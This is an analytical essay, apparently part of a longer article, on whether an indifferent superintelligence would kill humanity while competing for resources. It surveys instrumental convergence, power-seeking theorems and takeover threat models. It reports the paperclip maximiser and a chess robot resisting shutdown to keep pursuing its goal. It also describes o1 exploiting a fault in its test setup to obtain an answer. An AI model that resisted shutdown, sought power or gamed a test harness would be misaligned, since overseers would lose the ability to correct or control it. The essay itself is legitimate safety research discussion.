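# Whether an AI without human morality would wipe out humanity as a side effect of competing for resources

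## The claim and what it assumes

Some people who study artificial intelligence believe that a sufficiently capable AI would kill every human being without bearing anyone ill will. It would take the land, energy and materials that people need to survive and use them to pursue some goal of its own. The best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, reports that the institute's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon.

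The claim concerns a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly all tasks. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was good only at chess.

In everyday discussion, people usually state the claim loosely, saying that a mind without morals would find humans inefficient or in the way and get rid of them. Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won’t kill us*, supposes that a superintelligence would have no more regard for people than people have for ants or spiders. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, argues that we imagine AI rising against us because we credit it with human emotions and drives, which machines lack. This is a fair objection to the loose version of the claim, since contempt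 for the inefficient is a very human attitude.

The careful version of the claim is that an indifferent superintelligence, one that gives no weight to whether humans live, would cause human extinction while pursuing something else. This version starts from Cashmore's point that machines lack our drives, so that point does not refute it. An AI without our hatreds might also lack our scruples.

An AI could lack human morality without being indifferent to human survival. It might like having people around, or follow a fixed rule against killing them. The argument works only if the AI gives human survival no weight, or too little to ever affect a decision.

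### How the claim developed

The most famous illustration of the claim is the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom's 2003 paper imagined a well-meaning team that makes a big mistake in designing an AI's goals and creates a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns the whole Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom chose paperclips because they are arbitrary. They are harmless objects, and an AI could want to make them without being hostile to anyone.

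Five years later Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that the trouble did not depend on a silly goal. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation of the paper, describes a robot built only to play chess. The robot would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it could not play chess while off. It would copy itself onto other machines. It would also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, since more of them would help with almost any goal, and it would have no built-in concern for anyone hurt in the process. Omohundro compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He meant this as a warning about careless design, since the "drives" were tendencies that an AI would show unless its builders counteracted them.

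The most often quoted sentence is from Yudkowsky (2008), who wrote that an AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are made of atoms "which it can use for something else". It appears in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, in a passage about an AI with molecular nanotechnology (machinery that can build things atom by atom). Such an AI could rework all the matter in the solar system, and nobody could oppose it. The passage therefore assumes that the AI has enormous power as well as certain motives, which is easy to miss when the sentence is quoted alone.

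Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim, quoted on the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped, is that everyone will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". Soares summarized the argument on the podcast The Great Simplification in November 2025, saying that most objectives are easier to achieve in a transformed world and that people could not survive most of the transformations.

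The explanation of where the dangerous goal comes from changed between 2003 and 2025. Bostrom's paperclip AI got its goal from a design team's mistake, but in the newer account nobody chooses the goal. Soares explained on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that developers grow modern AIs rather than craft them. An automatic process adjusts a vast set of numbers until the system performs well in training, and the resulting drives may only resemble what the developers wanted. He compared this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar and fat that served them well until they invented foods like Oreos. MIRI goes further and holds that developers cannot yet cause a disaster by wishing for the wrong thing, because they have no reliable way to give an AI any particular wish. The paperclip story still illustrates what an AI with an alien goal might do, but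 its account of how the AI would get that goal is out of date.

### The chain of steps

Kornetzke (2026) complains in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* that people jump from "this could become vastly more intelligent than us" to extermination as though every step between were obvious. He is right that there are several steps, and each should be examined separately.

1. The AI is capable enough to take over. A takeover means that AIs seize effectively all power from humans against their will.
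2. It wants ever more resources. Its final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake, may be anything; resources are an instrumental goal, wanted only as a means.
3. Getting those resources destroys what people need to stay alive.
4. It has no sufficient reason to spare them. People are not useful enough to keep, and the AI does not care about them even slightly, or not enough to cover the cost of leaving them room.
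5. Nothing like a conscience stops it.

Steps 4 and 5 are easy to confuse. Step 4 concerns whether sparing people would, on balance, serve the AI's own goals. Step 5 concerns what stops a person from robbing a neighbour even when robbery would pay, such as guilt, sympathy, or a rule the person will not break. An AI could see no advantage in sparing people and still refuse to kill them. The popular word "inefficient" makes sense in step 4. In the online *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem", meaning that an AI would have better ways to get any job done than keeping people on to do it. That removes one reason to spare people, but the reason to kill them has to come from steps 2 and 3.

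The claim requires all five steps to hold, so it can be much less likely than any single step, and a critic needs to refute only one. If each step is 80% likely given the steps before it, the probability that all five hold is about 33%. The 80% figure is only an illustration, and proponents would put several of the steps close to 100%.

The 2025 book combines these steps into fewer premises. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer counts three explicit ones: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this is doomed. The second premise covers steps 2 to 5. The reviewer readily accepts step 1, and also accepts that most courses of action open to such an AI would kill people unless it actively wanted to protect them. But the book left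 the reviewer as uncertain as before about whether developers could make an AI want to protect people.

The same review points out that the book hardly defends its premise that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it long-term goals and the power to pursue them. Step 2 depends on this premise, because a superintelligent system that answered questions honestly and had no other goals would have no use for the Earth's crust. MIRI answers that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, so an AI good enough at solving such problems will be pursuing goals. It adds that this requires no human-like desires or emotions, and cites the chess program Stockfish, which keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does.

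### Byproduct, means and end

An AI might kill people for any of three reasons, which discussions of the subject tend to mix up. It might kill as a byproduct of pursuing something else, as a means of stopping people from interfering with its plans, or as an end in itself, out of hostility. These cases differ in what the AI would lose if everyone survived and it still got its resources. An AI that kills as a byproduct would lose nothing. One that kills as a means would still face people who could interfere, and a hostile one would have failed to get what it wanted.

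The careful version of the claim is about byproduct extinction, which here means extinction caused by an AI's pursuit of something else, when killing people is neither its goal nor its means. Yudkowsky's remark about an AI that has other uses for people's atoms is an example, odd as that sounds, because the AI wants the atoms and has no interest in the deaths.

Proponents often argue for two of the three reasons at once. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares 2023) begins with the energy in the biosphere and the sun, which an AI could use for other things. It adds that humans, having built one superintelligence, might build another if left alone, so the AI would have reason to prevent it. Soares calls the outcome overdetermined. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives both reasons in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical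 resources." MIRI writes that an AI pushing a ball up a hill would treat interfering humans as obstacles, just as it would treat a wall. In that example, killing them is a means to the AI's goal. The phrase "in the way" covers both humans who occupy something the AI could use and humans who oppose it.

The difference matters because the reasons depend on different facts. The byproduct argument is weak if an AI could leave people a habitable planet while giving up almost nothing. But an AI that fears what people might build next would still have a reason to kill them, and a hostile one even more so. The argument from rivalry depends on whether people could seriously threaten a superintelligence at all. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied at length under Soares's post, thought pure indifference was a possible cause of human deaths but less likely than three others: war between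 powerful AI systems, killing by weaker AIs during a takeover, and AI preferences that happen to conflict with human survival, including a dislike of humans. He put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%. Someone can therefore take the risk of AI causing mass death very seriously and still think the byproduct argument gets the main reason wrong.

### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

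Taking power from people is different from killing them all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines human extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*, and permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful human influence over where civilisation is going, with no realistic way of getting it back. Disempowered people could still be healthy and rich. Disempowerment could also happen without a takeover, if people handed one decision after another to machines until nobody could reverse the arrangement.

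A takeover by an AI would disempower people for as long as it lasted, but it takes further argument to show that it would kill them all. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would survive, since humans live in many places and in very different circumstances, and some could adapt to disasters that killed most of the others. Another commenter under Soares's post offered rough personal guesses about a takeover by a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers meant it to have. The commenter gave a 50% chance that it would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. Extinction would then have a one-in-three chance, making it less likely than not even after a takeover. The commenter later added that both mass death and extinction now seemed notably less likely than those estimates.

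Soares's position is less absolute than the title of his book. When pressed in the comments, he said he was not arguing with high confidence against humanity getting some small future, such as on an asteroid turned into a computer or in a zoo kept by aliens. He also counts some outcomes as death that others might not, such as an AI replacing people with improved copies of them. His main concern is who gets to shape the universe. A critic in the same thread objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed, which depends almost entirely on whether AI causes extinction or only disempowerment.

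### What is possible and what is likely

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom's 2012 paper states it, is that possible agents can combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. It is the standard reply to a common first objection to the paperclip maximiser, that anything so clever would see how stupid its goal was. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which can be used to count sand grains as well as to cure disease. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He limits the thesis to intelligence in this narrow sense to avoid the further dispute over whether a fully rational agent would recognise moral truths and act on them.

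The thesis is modest as a claim about possibility, and critics of the wider argument often grant its most important premise. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny a list of premises, Caplan (2016) immediately agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

But the thesis can't be used to estimate how likely a superintelligence is to have any particular goal. It implies only that high intelligence doesn't guarantee benevolence. On Bostrom's account, a superintelligence could be devoted to human welfare or to the digits of pi. Predicting its goals requires knowing which ones real developers are likely to produce with real training methods. Bostrom did think that a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build in than human-like values. But that is a separate claim about engineering, and he made it before anyone had trained a large language model on most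 of what humans have written.

Soares is more careful about this gap than many who repeat his argument. His 2023 post defends only the conditional claim that if an AI is utterly indifferent to us, it kills us. When readers objected that an AI might care a little, he answered, "with some exasperation", that the conditional alone does not show that we will probably all die, and that a key further premise is that AI is unlikely to care about us at all. He believes that premise because he thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the entire problem of giving it the right goals. He and Yudkowsky argue for the premise separately in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the premise is false, the conditional could still be true, but it would describe an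 AI that nobody is going to build.

As of December 2026, no one has built a superintelligence, so steps 1 and 3 of the chain concern future systems. AI models already work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Steps 2, 4 and 5 depend on an AI's goals and constraints, and researchers can look for early signs of those in current models.

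## Why an agent with almost any goal would want more resources

The case for step 2 of the chain, that the AI wants ever more resources, rests on instrumental convergence. This is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Almost everyone in the debate quotes the definition in Bostrom's 2012 paper. He writes that certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

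Omohundro's chess robot would gather resources because acting and computing both use them up. Bostrom adds that a narrow goal might not limit how much an AI wants. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use the matter of other star systems to build computers that plan for the planet and defences that protect it. Once it could build probes that copy themselves, a single launch would be enough to gather all this matter. Bostrom also notes an exception: an agent may do better not to gather resources if doing so takes too much effort or if it faces rivals as strong as itself.

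### Taking from a region the agent does not value

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this reasoning mathematically. In the model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and the resources it puts in a region determine what it can do there. Some actions use up resources and others yield more. When the agent stops, its score is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region. The agent is therefore a consequentialist, meaning it chooses actions only by how well their results serve its goals. Suppose people live in one of the regions, and the agent values every state of that region equally, whether or not anyone there is alive.

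Such an agent doesn't care about the human region for its own sake, but it may be able to use what is there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action a "cheap lunch" if it gives back everything it uses and yields something extra, as a solar panel eventually generates more energy than was used to make it. Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach in the other regions without taking anything from the human one. Let *U* be the score it can reach in those other regions with the proceeds of a cheap lunch in the human region. If *U* is greater than *u*, every optimal plan takes something from the human region. The same is true if the agent cares a little about the human region, as long as *U* > *u* + Δ, where Δ is the difference in value to the agent between the best and the worst that could happen there.

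"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" uses a toy world called the Bit Universe to illustrate why an agent would want more resources. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but only outside the human region. Suppose there are four 0s outside the human region and four bits inside it, whether 0s or 1s. Without touching the human region, the agent can burn two of the 0s outside to turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns the four human bits instead, it scores 4, so it burns them all. An agent that also wants 1s in the human region will still convert or burn nearly every bit there, which is probably not what people wanted.

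The theorems prove less than the toy Bit Universe suggests. They show only that the agent takes some resources, and one solar panel in a desert would count. The agent in the Bit Universe uses up everything in the region because every bit is fuel and it loses nothing by burning one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also assume that the agent always finds the best plan and is not part of the world it acts on. They admit that the theorems will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument convincing.

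The model is most useful for identifying what an objector has to deny. In the model, an agent leaves the human region alone only if taking resources from it would use more resources than it yields, or if the agent values that region enough. Plentiful resources elsewhere give the agent no reason to stay away, whereas Frank Tipler, for example, has suggested that powerful agents would leave humanity alone because resources are so plentiful.

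### Counting goals

Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked out what an agent would do in a region it did not care about. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied the broader question of what agents would do across all the goals they might have. A small decision tree shows the idea.

```
start ──┬── shut down ───── Off
        │
        └── stay on ──┬──── A
                      ├──── B
                      └──── C
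```

The agent can either shut down for good, which leads to the end state "Off", or stay on and pick one of three other end states. The rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these four end states in 24 different orders. In 6 of them "Off" has the highest reward, so the agent shuts down. In the other 18 it stays on, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive, because one of the other three end states has the highest reward.

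Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best result the agent could expect from there, averaged over the goals it might have. In the small tree, the best reward available after staying on averages 2.75, while "Off" averages 1.5. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the full definition:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

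Here *V*\* is the value of the best policy starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. E is the average over possible reward functions. The theorem applies when the futures open to an agent on one branch include a copy of those on another, after some relabelling of states. Then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states favour the branch with more options as favour the one with fewer. An agent that is shut down stays shut down, so shutdown does badly in almost any such comparison.

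The theorem is about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents which give great weight to the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes later theorems that extend the result to more kinds of decision rule and to the goals an agent might pick up in training. The theorem about training is also a mathematical result rather than an experimental one, and it assumes that the agent has learned some goal consistent with its training.

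Thorstad's most inventive objection replaces "Off" with Dreamland, a set of linked states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has ten states, the small tree has thirteen end states, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 10 out of 13 shufflings. The counting method that implied most agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most would choose Dreamland. If the method is right, developers can easily remove the danger by telling their AIs about Dreamland. Thorstad thinks it more likely that a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are much the same and value them alike. In that case, the number of states on a branch is a poor guide to what an agent will choose.

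He also doubts that an agent could easily have had the shuffled goals. Someone helping an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. There are more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make the person more likely to harm her.

Thorstad is right that 18 out of 24 is not a forecast, because whether an AI ends up valuing "Off" depends on how people trained it, which the theorem leaves out. But Dreamland is a weaker reply to the argument about resources, because its states are interchangeable, while energy and matter can be turned into things that differ in ways an agent might well care about.

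### When power ranks the options

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines which part of the thesis holds under fewer assumptions. His agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events. Each plan produces a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the final outcomes, and a position gives the agent more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random. Every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, every pattern of preferences is possible, and the agent almost certainly cares about something.

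Tarsney proves results for four ways of spelling out "a wider range".

| Position X gives more power than position Y if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides | is more likely to choose X |
| X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | almost certainly chooses X |
| X offers a copy of Y's lotteries under relabelled outcomes, and others besides | is at least as likely to choose X |
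| X extends such a copy in every direction | is more likely to choose X |

Survival fits the top row, because a living agent can get whatever result its death would have brought by doing nothing. Tarsney thinks all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to fitting the second row, since they help with any goal the agent might set itself, though he admits that this takes quite a bit of idealisation. An agent would also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to extend in every direction the range of outcomes it can bring about.

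Real choices seldom look like this, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to take. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at one in six. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome will take the first option, which guarantees success, while the second would give it a five-in-six chance. An agent that wants only one outcome will take the second, which gives it a chance of a half instead of a third. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing how many of the outcomes would satisfy the agent.

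The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better than that, whatever its goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that if future AIs have a good chance of gaining such power, instrumental convergence will predict their behaviour fairly well, unless seeking power requires large sacrifices or they can already expect to do very well without it. It may predict rather little if they live among many powerful parties, as people do now.

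The argument about an indifferent superintelligence falls within this exception, because step 1 already supposes that the AI could take over. Given Tarsney's result, step 2 therefore depends on step 1. An AI that was only one of several powerful agents would fit his other case.

He leaves open whether gaining power means taking it from others. For example, if everyone ordering a pizza will accept anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't give way, he expects power to be at least partly a contest.

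### Useful to have, rational to pursue

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* objects to the inference in Bostrom's definition from a thing's being useful to an agent's being likely to pursue it. Whether pursuing something useful is rational depends on what it would take to get it, the odds of success and the alternatives. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the money is worth less to him than the time it would take to get it, and he would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

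To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and draws her desires at random from all possible desires. He proves that in any one-off decision she is exactly as likely to prefer option A to option B as B to A, even when A is seizing the world's resources and B is continuing to calculate digits of pi.

This is consistent with Tarsney's theorems because the two men describe outcomes differently. In Tarsney's trees, an agent can reach the same outcome by different routes, so a position with more routes is better or at least no worse. Gallow thinks real decisions do not work like that. A world in which Sia calculates pi without interruption is a different world from one in which she first stops to repurpose humanity's atoms, and she may care about the difference. If her desires are random over complete worlds, she is as likely to dislike the interruption as to like its results.

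Gallow finds some tendencies in Sia, an agent with random desires. She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many decisions, she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. In a series of choices, she tends to favor options that allow more choices later. None of these is a tendency to survive or to gather resources. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, after which she has no more choices, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Playing allows more possible choices later, so if she fixes her whole plan in advance, she will probably play.

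A commenter on Gallow's argument objected that most random utility functions would make it valuable to gain control of the world early and use that control later. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about what randomly sampled desires would lead to in that case. Clark answers more directly that if a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down halfway makes success less likely. This argument doesn't require averaging over goals.

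I think Gallow's result is correct but narrower in scope than it looks. A random set of desires over complete worlds is hardly recognisable as a goal. An AI that wants digits of pi, cured patients or paperclips cares about a few features of the world and ignores most of the rest, including how it got its materials, so resources are useful to it. But this assumes something about what AIs will want, and proponents sometimes write as if they needed no such assumption. Gallow concludes that we need careful empirical work on the desires AI systems are likely to have.

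### Why people don't rob banks

Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to conflate when discussing convergence. *Goal Realization* is the claim that things such as power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. An argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest claim, but Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the weakest.

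His main example is a bank robbery. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. These are moral reasons. For someone who lacked them and could get away with it, the money looks like a good reason to rob the bank. The example therefore gives little comfort about an indifferent AI, since it suggests that agents do have a reason to seek resources and that morality provides much of the restraint.

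Some of Thorstad's case doesn't depend on morality. He points out that most people find ruling the world unappealing, whatever their chances of success, and Gallow's reasons for not pursuing a billion dollars are the time and risk involved. An AI might have similar preferences, or face similar limits on time and similar risks. But a superintelligence that could take resources easily would have less to lose by trying, and any aversion to ruling would have to come from its training.

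Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also point out that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. An indifferent AI, by definition, lacks that concern.

Thorstad's deeper disagreement with proponents is about whether anyone will build such an AI. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care so little about disempowering humanity that the gains outweighed its concern, and Thorstad finds no existing case of training gone wrong that comes close. He also thinks language models' moral understanding makes such a failure less likely. If he is right, an indifferent AI would still want resources, but people might never build one.

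### An AI content with little

Another objection is that an AI's goals might be easy to satisfy. Suppose it wanted exactly 32 paperclips. Bostrom answers that it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the AI would continue as long as it valued no other action more. Even a slight preference for saving effort could therefore make it stop. If avoiding another check were worth a millionth as much to it as success, it would skip a check that raised its chance of success by only one in a billion.

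In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would be easygoing. The simplest is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He adds that training an AI on harder and harder problems teaches it to be tenacious. For example, OpenAI's model o1 was attempting a computer security challenge when the program it had to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a second fault in the test setup, and used it to start a new copy of the program that gave it the answer.

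This argument's premises about companies are plausible, and it shows that developers will discard AIs that give up too soon, but not that they will favour AIs that always want more. The o1 model was tenacious in pursuit of something small, a single piece of text. A customer who wants a program fixed doesn't need an AI that goes on to acquire more resources after fixing it. The argument is stronger for open-ended assignments such as making money, where, as Yudkowsky notes, doing more can always bring a little more profit.

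He also argues that an AI built to settle for "good enough", called a satisficer, might create one that doesn't. A satisficer accepts any plan that passes some threshold. Building a powerful maximiser to do the work could pass, and might even take the least effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point. The logic is sound, so satisficing can't guarantee safety. But a satisficer would have many acceptable plans to choose from, and the argument doesn't show that it would pick this one.

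Yudkowsky's most ambitious reply is that one unbounded want is enough. If training gives an AI a hundred different wants, and just one of them can always be served a little better with a little more energy, then the AI has a reason to collect all the energy it can. This follows only if none of the other ninety-nine wants outweighs that one. Yudkowsky also claims that training would probably produce such a want. He says that goals without limits on space, time and effort are simpler, so an automatic search is more likely to find them. He presents this as part of a longer technical analysis and gives no evidence for it in the post.

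### Many goals instead of one

The paperclip maximiser ranks everything on a single scale. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no real intelligence could work that way. Evolution gave animals and people many separate values, such as hunger, fear and affection, which apply in different situations and limit one another. He thinks these values also make intelligence possible, because they direct attention to the few things that matter. An agent that judged every possible action by its effect on one goal would never finish. Even a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents as well as people.

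Heylighen is probably right that a capable AI would have many values, but limited computation doesn't prevent an agent from pursuing a goal. Chess programs can't examine 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences either, yet they play to win and beat every human by using rules of thumb about which positions are promising. "Get more energy and computing power" is a similar rule of thumb, and an agent that can't foresee what it will need has even more reason to stock up on things that are useful for nearly anything.

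An agent with many goals has more uses for resources, but it is also more likely to have a goal that counts against taking them from people. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore restates the convergence argument for sets of goals. In that version, proponents must show that agents with a wide range of goal sets would resist shutdown in situations where their actions would lead to catastrophe. This is harder than showing that survival helps with each goal separately.

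Agents may also lack a single scale for ranking all outcomes. Tarsney assumes an expected utility maximiser but is sceptical of the argument that enough optimisation would turn any agent into one. Clark acknowledges that his argument does not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences, which sometimes does not prefer one option to another but does not consider them equally good either. A leading proposal for making AIs accept shutdown is to deliberately give them incomplete preferences.

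### What is left of step 2

Clark defends a version of the convergence argument but concedes to Gallow that showing which way an agent is pushed, without showing how strongly, yields "an incentive, not a prediction". An agent has this incentive if it chooses actions by their results, has some use for more resources, would gain more from them than it gives up to get them, and values nothing that taking them would damage enough to outweigh the gain. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) likewise treats the thesis as conditional, and concludes that the philosophical criticisms don't remove the safety concern but do change what its defenders need to show with evidence.

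An indifferent superintelligence would meet more of these conditions than most agents. It would place no value on human survival, and its abilities would make many resources easy to obtain. The least certain condition is that it would keep wanting more, because a superintelligence with a modest task and a slight preference for stopping would have little reason to expand. If its goals are open-ended, it would have a strong incentive to take what people depend on, and something else in its goals or constraints would have to stop it.

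## How expansion without regard for people could kill them

Step 3 of the chain is the claim that an AI's expansion would use up or ruin what people need to stay alive. This needs its own argument, even if the AI wants resources, because it could in principle expand through empty space and leave the inhabited parts of Earth alone.

### What happens to whatever an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to things people value when a machine's objective omits them. The model describes the world by a list of *L* attributes, each a quantity that people would like more of. The attributes share limited resources, so past a certain point one can rise only if another falls. Each has a minimum value. People cannot change the world themselves. They give a robot an objective that counts only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the robot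 keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on one that counts, so the world would not yet have settled.

Suppose each of 100 plots of land holds either a factory or a farm. People need both, so let their welfare be the number of factories multiplied by the number of farms. The robot's objective is only the number of factories.

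| Factories | Farms | Robot's score | People's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

People gain from the first forty conversions, so anyone watching would think the objective was good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in their own example, a system that recommends content. It optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality, and ignores content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility rises, levels off and then falls.

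Their second theorem gives the conditions under which people end up arbitrarily badly off, whichever attributes the objective counts. Roughly, any change to the world must become impossible or undesirable if taken far enough, so that no amount of one good can make up for the loss of the others. At least one attribute the objective omits must also be able to fall low enough. If 40 farms were guaranteed in the example, the robot would stop at 60 factories, and welfare would be 2,400, far better than at the start.

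The result also fails if the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its present level, since any improvement in its score is then an improvement for people. And it can fail if people watch the robot and regularly give it a new objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates work if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its objective, which it wouldn't do if it took over.

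An indifferent AI is an extreme case of the model because its objective omits, among other things, human survival, which has a minimum value of zero. But the theorem assumes that resources are shared. Whether a superintelligence's projects would compete with human life for resources depends on physics.

### Land and materials

The atoms in people's bodies, the subject of Yudkowsky's remark, are worth far less to an AI than the places people live. All living people together weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a tenth of a trillionth of Earth's mass. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025) lists several ways an industrial expansion could kill people: it might boil the oceans, take apart the biosphere or the whole planet for materials, or kill people who are only mildly in the way. Greenblatt thinks that if AIs held all the power and had no motive to keep humans alive,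 everyone would die, probably as a byproduct of such an expansion.

Land is valuable partly because it collects sunlight. Sunlight delivers about 180 watts to each square metre of ground, averaged over day and night. If solar panels covered all the land on Earth and turned a fifth of this into electricity, they would yield about 5,400 terawatts (trillion watts). Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts. An AI economy that started at that level and ran on such panels could double its energy use eight times before it had covered every field, forest and town.

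It could start with deserts instead of farmland. The Sahara alone has room for the first four doublings, and panels can also float on the sea. But each doubling needs as much new area as the panels already cover, so half the land would still be free just before the last one. Using deserts first only delays the conflict over farmland, unless growth stops or moves elsewhere.

How long this would take depends on how fast machines can build more machines. *How fast is post AGI growth*, a podcast episode from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that an economy that reproduces itself without paid labour would double roughly once a year. At that rate, eight doublings would take about eight years. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* points out one limit on this speed, which is that an economy running on solar panels cannot grow faster than the panels generate the energy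 used to make them.

A commenter under Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* doubted that an AI would bother to take every patch of land. People find ants annoying but have never exterminated them, because it isn't worth the effort, and an AI with a limited number of machines might have better things to do than strip Antarctica. Another commenter replied that an AI short of machines would build more. That answer is convincing for good farmland, which an expanding industry would want early, but less so for remote islands, where people could hold out for as long as the climate allowed.

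### Burning the biosphere

Living things are also fuel. Soares wrote that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, and added that he had not done the calculation for years.

Soares's figure is roughly right as an average for land, although it is much too high for deserts and the open ocean and too low for rainforest. Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly all of it on land, which means roughly 900 billion tonnes of dry matter. Each kilogram releases about 18 megajoules when it burns. Spread over the world's land, this comes to about 110 megajoules per square metre, or about seven days' sunlight at the ground, at about 16 megajoules a day.

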